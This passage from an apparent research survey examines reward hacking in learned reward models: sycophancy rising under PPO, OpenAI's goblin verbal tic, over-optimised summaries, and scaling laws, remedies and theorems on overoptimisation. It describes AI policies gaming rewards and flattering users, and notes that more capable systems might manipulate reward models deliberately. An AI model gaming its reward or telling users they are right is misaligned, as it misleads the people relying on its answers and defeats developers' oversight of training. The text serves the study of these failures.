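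Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the largest measured effect on a policy in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used ordinary PPO to optimise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against it. The sycophancy rate, measured on questions where the user disputes a correct answer, rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. Helpfulness also rose, from 44.8 to 79.2, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 62.3% of the time. Two other base models changed in much the same way. A developer tracking only helpfulness and win rate would have judged the training a clear success. But HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and commercial developers now have better data and more safeguards, so these figures probably overstate the effect in current products.

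Replacing human labellers with a language model does not necessarily help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to judgements by Gemma, a Google language model that followed Anthropic's written constitution for Claude. The fitted model rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The model was a weighted sum of readable criteria, so the researchers could see and change the weight on sycophancy.

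Sycophancy also has causes other than the reward. Sharma and colleagues found some in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning. Some forms increased during that training, but best-of-n sampling with the same preference model reduced two forms in an earlier Claude model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised the rate of inappropriate agreement across 14 models by about seven percentage points just by placing a profile of the user before the question. A released assistant's sycophancy therefore doesn't directly measure how far it has exploited a learned reward.

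### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed account of a reward going wrong in a recent commercial product. It explains why several generations of OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

The company first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

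The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world were partly responsible.

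Training was also responsible. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were.

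OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but as mentions increased under those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit spread further when OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

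OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

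OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was a reward model trained on human comparisons, a language model applying written criteria, or something else, so this is not a proven case of a policy exploiting a preference-trained reward model. But the mechanism would work with any of them. Creature metaphors are one way of being playful, the reward scored them too highly, and training made them common.

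The spread of the habit matters more to the argument about safety than the goblins do. A reward applied in one narrow setting can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, and removing the reward does not remove its effects from existing models and data. Staff could trace this habit because they could search for a few unusual words. A slight tendency to reassure users would have been much harder to find.

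### How common and how serious

These cases suggest that hackability is a practical concern as well as a theoretical one. Policies have exploited rewards in simulated robots, Atari games and language models, including language models in products with very large numbers of users. Most of the exploitation was partial, however. Policies that became more long-winded or sycophantic usually also improved in ways that people or automated judges valued, so a detected bias does not necessarily mean that the training run failed.

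The harm also varied greatly. The false grasp and the goblins did almost no harm, and longer answers mostly waste readers' time. Sycophancy is more serious because it affects people who rely on the answer, such as someone with a mistaken belief about a medicine. These people are also unlikely to complain about being told they are right. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in 2025 because of sycophancy. Unjustified confidence may be as harmful, but researchers have measured its effects on policies less often.

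This evidence doesn't show how often exploitation happens, because nobody has counted the training runs in which it did not. Researchers look for failures, often with tests designed to provoke them, and tend to publish the striking ones. Shapira and colleagues, for example, told a model to write half of their candidate answers in agreement with the user's mistake. Lamparth and colleagues reported runs in which a current reward model left accuracy unchanged, but only because they needed a comparison for their runs with a length penalty.

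Other omissions make exploitation look rarer than it is. OpenAI began investigating the goblins because users complained about the model's manner, and companies have little reason to publish problems that nobody outside has noticed. Errors of perception are especially likely to go uncounted, since evaluators record a false grasp as a success if it fools all of them. Academic work also omits evidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without creating another. Thirteen never measured whether the resulting policy was better.

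## How far a learned reward can be optimised before quality falls

Policies that end up exploiting a reward model often improve first. If developers could stop training before quality fell, they might get most of the benefit of a learned reward and avoid most of the harm, even though almost every learned reward is hackable. Whether this works depends on how soon quality starts to fall, how steeply it falls, and whether developers can detect the decline.

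### Summaries that got better, then worse

To test how far a learned reward can be optimised, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts using the same reward model. They varied the KL penalty, so some policies moved much further from the reference policy than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation made labellers like the policies' summaries more. With further optimisation, labellers preferred these summaries far less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with their choices.

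An over-optimised policy produced bizarre summaries. For a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by some swearing and a misspelt plea for help. Nearly all the published samples follow this template, whatever the post was about.

A separate test suggests that the pleas came from an error in the reward model. The team took human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one behind the strange summaries, scored the altered version higher 65.7% of the time. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did so only 25.5% of the time. Such an error does little harm when a reward model scores ordinary summaries,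 since many Reddit posts do end by asking for advice. But a policy trained hard enough against that reward model may learn to add a plea for help to every summary.

The team also ran best-of-n sampling with human judges, up to n = 2,048. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level when summaries were selected by ROUGE, a hand-written formula that scores word overlap, than when they were selected by a reward model. So the learned reward could be optimised further than ROUGE before quality fell, but it still had a limit.

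### A reward model in place of the judges

Measuring such a curve precisely would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

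As the policy drifted from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gold reward gained over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient a mostly determines how fast quality rises at first, and b how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both coefficients depend on the reward model, its data and the optimisation method.

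Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit is not strong evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b · log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and the gain there is b · exp(a/b − 1).

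With the invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the largest possible gain. Drift grows so slowly with the number of samples that a developer would need millions per prompt to lose the whole gain.

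Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when KL is 7.4 nats and falls to zero at about 55 nats. Past that point the policy is worse than before training, and longer training can take it there without much extra compute.

### Why the curve turns down

A reward model's scores can be too optimistic without quality ever falling. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing answers with high proxy rewards then partly selects for lucky noise. The share of any increase in proxy reward that is real equals

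variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in the reward model's score is real, so more optimisation still improves the answers.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in quality mostly to distribution shift. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length keeps rewarding longer answers after extra length has stopped improving them. In their interpretation, noise reduces a, while distribution shift accounts for most of b. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a developer can tolerate exaggerated scores but not a policy that gets worse as its scores rise.

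### Larger reward models, more labels and larger policies

With the policy and data fixed, increasing the size of the reward model changed both coefficients smoothly for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, a could stay the same at every size while b shrank as the reward model grew. In the example above, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the largest gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

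More data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. Stiennon and colleagues found that the accuracy of reward models trained on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons rose by about 1.1% for each doubling of the data and about 1.8% for each doubling of the model's size.

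Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger policy exploited the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This would be reassuring if it held for today's models, but the finding rests on only those two sizes, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes.

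### What a gold reward model leaves out

One of Gao and colleagues' examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it was an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

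Results on a single question are much noisier than averages over many, but this example shows that a gold model makes errors too. It scores a wrong answer to the riddle above the right one, so optimising the gold score directly would also have favoured a wrong answer.

The proxies and the gold model were all versions of GPT-3, so they may make similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason their results might not transfer to real feedback. If a proxy shares an error with the gold model, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score, so that score will start to fall later than scores from careful human judges would.

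The experiment also assumes that labels record what people want, so it cannot measure the harm from wrong labels, as in the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable systems might do so. The trends could then stop holding, so they advise caution in extrapolating them.

### A test with newer models

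Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, found the n at which the gold score was highest, and recorded that peak.

The peak gain rose roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) grows very slowly, increasing by a factor of only 1.4 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain need not grow by the same factor, because the fitted line has an intercept. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Both fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. The pattern held when the team added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels.

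A simple model of how far optimisation can improve quality treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In this model, a policy that drifts K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), which matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The number of comparisons sets a second limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, for a gain of roughly σ√(2 · log(2M)). Drifting past the point where the two limits meet brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

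Under this model, the safe amount of drift grows by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons, which allows roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-n. The model does not give a starting value, because that depends on how much can be learned from comparisons on one prompt about answers to another. It also unrealistically assumes that comparisons provide no information about other answers, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise.

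The experiment shows that the slow growth with data holds for newer models and a much larger gold model. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers they had already generated, without training a policy or checking the results against human judgements. They name both as next steps. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to reward models that write out a verdict instead of giving a single number.

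### Stopping early and limiting drift

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before the peak, and the fitted curves suggest that the timing need not be exact. Stopping at half the peak's distance, which is a quarter of its KL, still gives 75% of the largest gain with best-of-n and 85% with reinforcement learning. Going 50% past the peak loses 25% of that gain with best-of-n and 11% with reinforcement learning. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies can therefore stop well short of it and get most of the gain.

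Somebody has to find out roughly where quality starts to fall, and the proxy score doesn't show this because it keeps rising past that point. People could compare answers from successive versions of the policy with a fixed set of reference answers. If one version wins 65% of its comparisons and the next wins 60%, it takes about 750 judgements of each before the difference is twice its standard error. A large company can afford that for a general measure of quality, but probably not for every kind of request or every way an answer might be bad.

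In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty, often presented as protection against overoptimisation, worked like early stopping. The penalty made policies stop drifting sooner, but at a given KL it did not measurably improve their gold scores. It did raise their proxy scores, which made those scores even more misleading. The team warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

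Developers can also set a firm limit on KL instead of penalising it. A limit is explicit, but they still need to know how high it should be. Average KL is also a poor guide to how behaviour has changed. Suppose a policy behaves as before on 99% of prompts, but on the rest it always gives a dangerous answer that it used to give once in 1,000 times. The divergence on those prompts is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.07 nats. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour within a small KL budget.

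### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Its members may make different errors, so disagreement between them is a sign that a score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five members. One takes the mean score, worst-case optimisation takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean minus a multiple of the variance between members.

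Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble give an ordinary answer a score of 1.5. Four of them give a strange answer 1, and the fifth wrongly gives it 5. The strange answer has the higher mean, 1.8, so a policy trained on the mean will learn to give it. Both cautious methods give the ordinary answer a higher score. Taking the lowest score gives 1.5 for the ordinary answer and 1 for the strange one. Subtracting half the variance from the mean still gives 1.5 for the ordinary answer, but the strange answer's variance is 2.56, so its score falls to 0.52.

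The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. In some runs, the team reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, both cautious methods prevented any visible overoptimisation, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% with noisy labels and by about 30% without noise.

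Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious ensemble methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the final gold score. So, unlike early stopping, ensembles appear to make the final policy better as well as safer.

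However, the experiment's conditions favoured ensembles. Every member started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting values of its final layer and the order of its data. Those differences are enough to make members react differently to random label noise, but human errors are not random. If labellers consistently prefer confident answers, all five members will learn to prefer them, and neither the lowest score nor the variance will reveal the problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) concludes more cautiously that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

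### Collecting new labels between rounds

Ensembles detect some unreliable scores but, unlike new labels, add no information about what people want. Collecting labels on the policy's latest answers between rounds of training also counters distribution shift directly.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then covers d/k and gains (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

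R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Using k rounds gains b · d · log k more than using a single round. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, one round gains 1.36, two gain 2.30 and four gain 3.24. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed. The first assumption is probably too optimistic, because better answers are harder to tell apart. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models agreed with labellers only 62% of the time on pairs of summaries from a policy already trained on human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining on updated feedback slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

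New labels still seem the most promising remedy for errors that people can see. If anyone had compared the fridge summary with a normal one, the next reward model would have learned to give the fridge summary a low score. New labels would not have helped with the false grasp, because evaluators watching the robot from the same angle would have approved of it again.

### Whether cautious early training can backfire

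All of these remedies are based on the assumption that caution reduces exploitation. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that caution can increase it. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three learned reward models as the reward, and checked its answers against the known ones.

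They measured hacking by rescaling the proxy reward and accuracy, then adding up how far the reward rose above accuracy during training. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. They suggest that conservative training made the policy's answers less varied, that the reward models disagreed more on those answers, and that reinforcement learning then exploited the disagreement.

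The evidence for this is weak. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper gives no error bars. The entropy of the policies' answers, a measure of their variety, was almost the same at all three levels, although the explanation depends on it differing. The paper states that entropy falls or stays level as β rises, but the proof in its appendix shows the reverse. The penalty for drifting during reinforcement learning was also larger for the more conservative versions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the earlier training.

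Sahoo and colleagues are probably right that developers should not rely on a high β alone as a safeguard, because a policy can stay close to its reference policy and still give answers that the reward models score badly. The reward models in this experiment had learned from comparisons on general instructions and might not have been able to judge mathematics. However, the results do not show that a high β makes hacking worse.

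### Predictions without a gold score

A developer training a real assistant usually wants to know when to stop but has no gold score. Early optimisation will probably help, with gains that slow as the policy drifts. A larger reward model or more comparisons will probably raise the peak and move it further away. Choosing among a handful of samples seems much less likely to go past the peak than long reinforcement learning.

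The proxy score may also help in comparing optimisation methods, which KL does not. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers rated best-of-n and PPO policies about equally when their average proxy rewards were equal, although the PPO policies had drifted further from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores for the two methods, except that reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

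Predicting the peak is much harder. Suppose the true coefficients are a = 1 and b = 0.25, and a developer uses human judges to measure the gain at 1 and 2.25 nats, which correspond to about 6 and 25 samples. With perfect measurements, the formula correctly puts the peak at 4 nats. If the second measurement is 5% too high, the formula puts the peak at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and if it is 5% too low, at 2.9 nats, or about 48 samples. Human evaluations are rarely accurate to within 5%, so a developer would need measurements close to the peak to find it, and could then search for it directly instead of using the formula.

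Developers could instead run their own gold-model experiment, in which a large reward model labels the data used to train a smaller one. This would at least show whether their training method overoptimises quickly or slowly. But they should treat the peak they find as an upper limit on safe optimisation, because the experiment can't detect errors that both models share.

These curves also describe averages, which can hide rare, severe failures just as average win rates can.

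Replacing the gold model with human judges avoids the gold model's errors, but people make errors of their own. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers even though training had roughly doubled that model's rate of sycophancy, and people who like agreeable answers might have made the same choice. If labellers reward a fault throughout training, their measured preference may never fall, so a developer who waits for it to fall may not know when to stop.

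## Whether an accurate reward model is safe to optimise

Developers who cannot tell from a policy's answers when to stop training might check the reward model instead. An easy check is to hold back some of the human comparisons and count how many the reward model predicts correctly. Researchers dispute whether any such check can justify training a policy against the reward model. Several theorems give conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward is safe, but they are useful only if a developer can confirm that those conditions hold.

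### Low average error and high regret

A reward model is trained on data drawn from a distribution of prompts and answers, called the training distribution. Its expected error is the average gap between its scores and the true reward over that distribution. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies when a low expected error guarantees low regret, meaning that the trained policy earns nearly as much true reward as the best available policy.

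If the training distribution gives every possible behaviour some probability, a small enough expected error provably guarantees low regret. The error on any one behaviour cannot exceed the average error divided by that behaviour's probability. So as the average error shrinks, the error on every behaviour shrinks too, until the learned and true rewards have the same best policies.

But the required accuracy depends on the probability of the rarest behaviour, and Fluri acknowledges in a summary of the paper that this makes the guarantee rather useless in practice. If a language model gives each of the 100 tokens in an answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^−30. No realistic amount of data could reduce the average error that far.

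For any fixed level of error, some training distributions allow high regret. Suppose the reference policy gives one bad answer to a prompt once in 1,000 times. This answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it at 10. All other answers have a true reward of 1 and a score of 1. The average error is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Under the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, the odds of the bad answer are

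(0.001 / 0.999) · exp((10 − 1) / β)

With β = 2, the trained policy gives the bad answer about 8% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.92. With β = 1, it gives the bad answer 89% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.11. Best-of-n with 16 samples would give the bad answer 1.6% of the time.

Rarer answers are more dangerous, because the same average error then allows a larger mistake:

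| Probability of the bad answer before training | Highest score it can have if the average error is 0.01 | Probability after training, β = 2 | Probability after training, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2% | 5 | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.3% | 89% |
| 0.05% | 20 | 87% | over 99.9% |

If the bad answer has probability p, its score can be as high as 0.01/p. Under the KL penalty, it needs a lead of only about β · log(1/p) over the other answers to become as common as all of them together. As p falls, the possible score grows much faster than the required lead, so the penalty cannot offset it.

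Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem persists under a wide range of penalties, including the usual combination of Bradley-Terry comparisons and a KL penalty. A reward model can predict people's choices between the reference policy's answers almost perfectly and still produce a policy with high regret. This requires every prompt to have a bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough. Fluri and colleagues expect language models to meet this condition, because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

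Choosing the training data more carefully may not help, because no training distribution is safe if harmful answers can be written in enough different styles. Fluri's summary describes a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer could be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 1,000 such styles that do not overlap, at least one of them makes up no more than a thousandth of any dataset. The reward model could then overrate that style by 10 points and still have an average error of only 0.01.

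These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model with low error would lead to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce that model. In practice, a network that has learned to penalise bomb instructions in plain English will probably penalise many versions with emojis too. According to the summary, the results are weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes systems. They show that low average error is not enough to establish that a reward model is safe to optimise, but they don't show that most accurate reward models are dangerous.

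The paper also shows that, for training without a penalty, a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. Computing these inequalities requires the true reward, which developers who need a reward model don't have.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues ask only that the trained policy do better than the base policy, and assume a positive correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward over what the base policy does. If we measure each improvement in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, their theorem is

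true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of how many times more often the trained policy gives an answer than the base policy did, minus 1. If the right-hand side of the inequality is positive, the true reward must have risen. The theorem therefore suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². This penalty is much harsher than a KL penalty on answers that the base policy rarely gave. If a policy always gives an answer that the base policy gave once in 1,000 times, the KL divergence is only 6.9 nats, but √χ² is about 32.

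To apply the theorem to the rare bad answer, we need some differences in quality that the reward model scores correctly. Suppose half of the ordinary answers have a true reward of 1 and half have a true reward of 3, and the reward model scores them all correctly. The bad answer still has a true reward of 0 and a score of 10. The correlation between score and true reward is then 0.95.

- A policy that always gives the bad answer raises the proxy by 7.8 standard deviations, but the penalty term is 9.7. The theorem allows the true reward to fall by 2.0 standard deviations, which is almost exactly what happens.
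- A policy that always gives one of the better ordinary answers is sure to gain at least 0.69 standard deviations of true reward, and actually gains 1.0.

With a KL penalty and β = 1, the trained policy would give the bad answer 66% of the time. The optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty gives it about 3% of the time, which is still roughly 33 times as often as before training. This increase is possible because the theorem applies only to the average true reward, and better ordinary answers can make up for more frequent bad ones.

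Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five settings where they could measure a true reward. The language-model test used a larger reward model as the true reward. Higher numbers are better:

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
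| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than its base policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the policy learned to block the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could move freely.

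Penalising changes in visit counts instead of changes in individual actions made the largest difference between the penalties. In the insulin simulation, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, which barely changed its actions, and still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range over time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that nearly every penalty on individual actions fails to guarantee an improvement in such tasks. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two approaches are the same, and the chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL was small. The distinction would matter more for language-model agents that take many steps.

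These results use the best of several penalty strengths for each method, and finding the best one required the true reward. A developer would instead have to set the strength from the correlation r, which they can estimate by comparing the reward model's scores with careful human judgements of the base policy's answers. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing the bad one. If it is missed, the estimated correlation would be 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. The guarantee is therefore most likely to fail when the error is too rare to show up in the estimate.

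Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also point out that the true correlation is uncertain. Their method trains the policy against the worst true reward that has a chosen correlation r with the proxy. They report better worst-case results than the original method in their experiments. A cautious developer could set r low and accept a smaller improvement, but would still need a reason to believe that the real correlation is at least r. A correlation under the base policy also provides no information about behaviour that the base policy never shows.

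### Stopping while the true reward must still be rising

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this effect geometrically and derives a rule for stopping optimisation before it occurs.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward increases fastest in one direction in that space. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. Training on the proxy first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side of the solid, it has to move along that side, and the true reward may then fall even though the proxy is still rising.

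Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it is moving at an angle of at most φ + θ to the true reward's direction. The true reward must therefore rise as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ

The developer can measure cos φ by dividing the proxy's rate of increase, per unit of change in visit counts, by its fastest possible rate. Training should stop when this ratio reaches 50% if θ is 30 degrees, or 87% if θ is 60 degrees.

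Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Almost all of these proxies were presumably hackable in the formal sense, so most hackable proxies in this experiment did not cause such a fall. The rule prevented every fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

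The rule depends on a correct limit for the angle. If the limit is too low, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements. That seems feasible in a small grid but much harder for a language model. For a single prompt, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between the two rewards when every possible answer counts equally. Errors on rare answers would therefore count fully towards a correct limit, although they barely affect a correlation under the base policy. But most possible answers are nonsense that no policy would write and nobody would label.

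### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error and studies when a KL penalty can keep the error under control. Whether it can depends partly on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as values get larger, as with financial returns.

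If a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies provably have an extremely high average score but almost no KL divergence from it. Suppose the base policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Another policy could match the base policy except that, once in 10,000 answers, it gives an answer that scores above a million. This would raise the average score by at least 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats. If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, raising the average by 100 would require at least 95 nats.

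If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy can have almost unlimited proxy reward while doing no better than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

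Developers can partly check for heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random text were roughly normal, as were the larger model's scores for text written by a chatbot. The larger model's scores for random text were harder to classify. The team also searched for text that the larger model overrated. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, but nobody can search every possible text, and the tests measured scores rather than errors. Developers can also cap the reward, which directly prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

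The independence assumption is much less plausible. In the first rare-answer example, no score is above 10, so the tails are as light as possible, but with β = 1 the policy still gives the bad answer 89% of the time. All of the error falls on the bad answer, so it is not independent of the true reward.

A reward model can also be unsafe to optimise even when its errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors. The selected answers' true quality never averages more than one standard deviation above the mean, however strictly a developer selects for score.

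Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. Checking for this dependence would require knowing the true reward of the highest-scoring answers, which the reward model was supposed to predict. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

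### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

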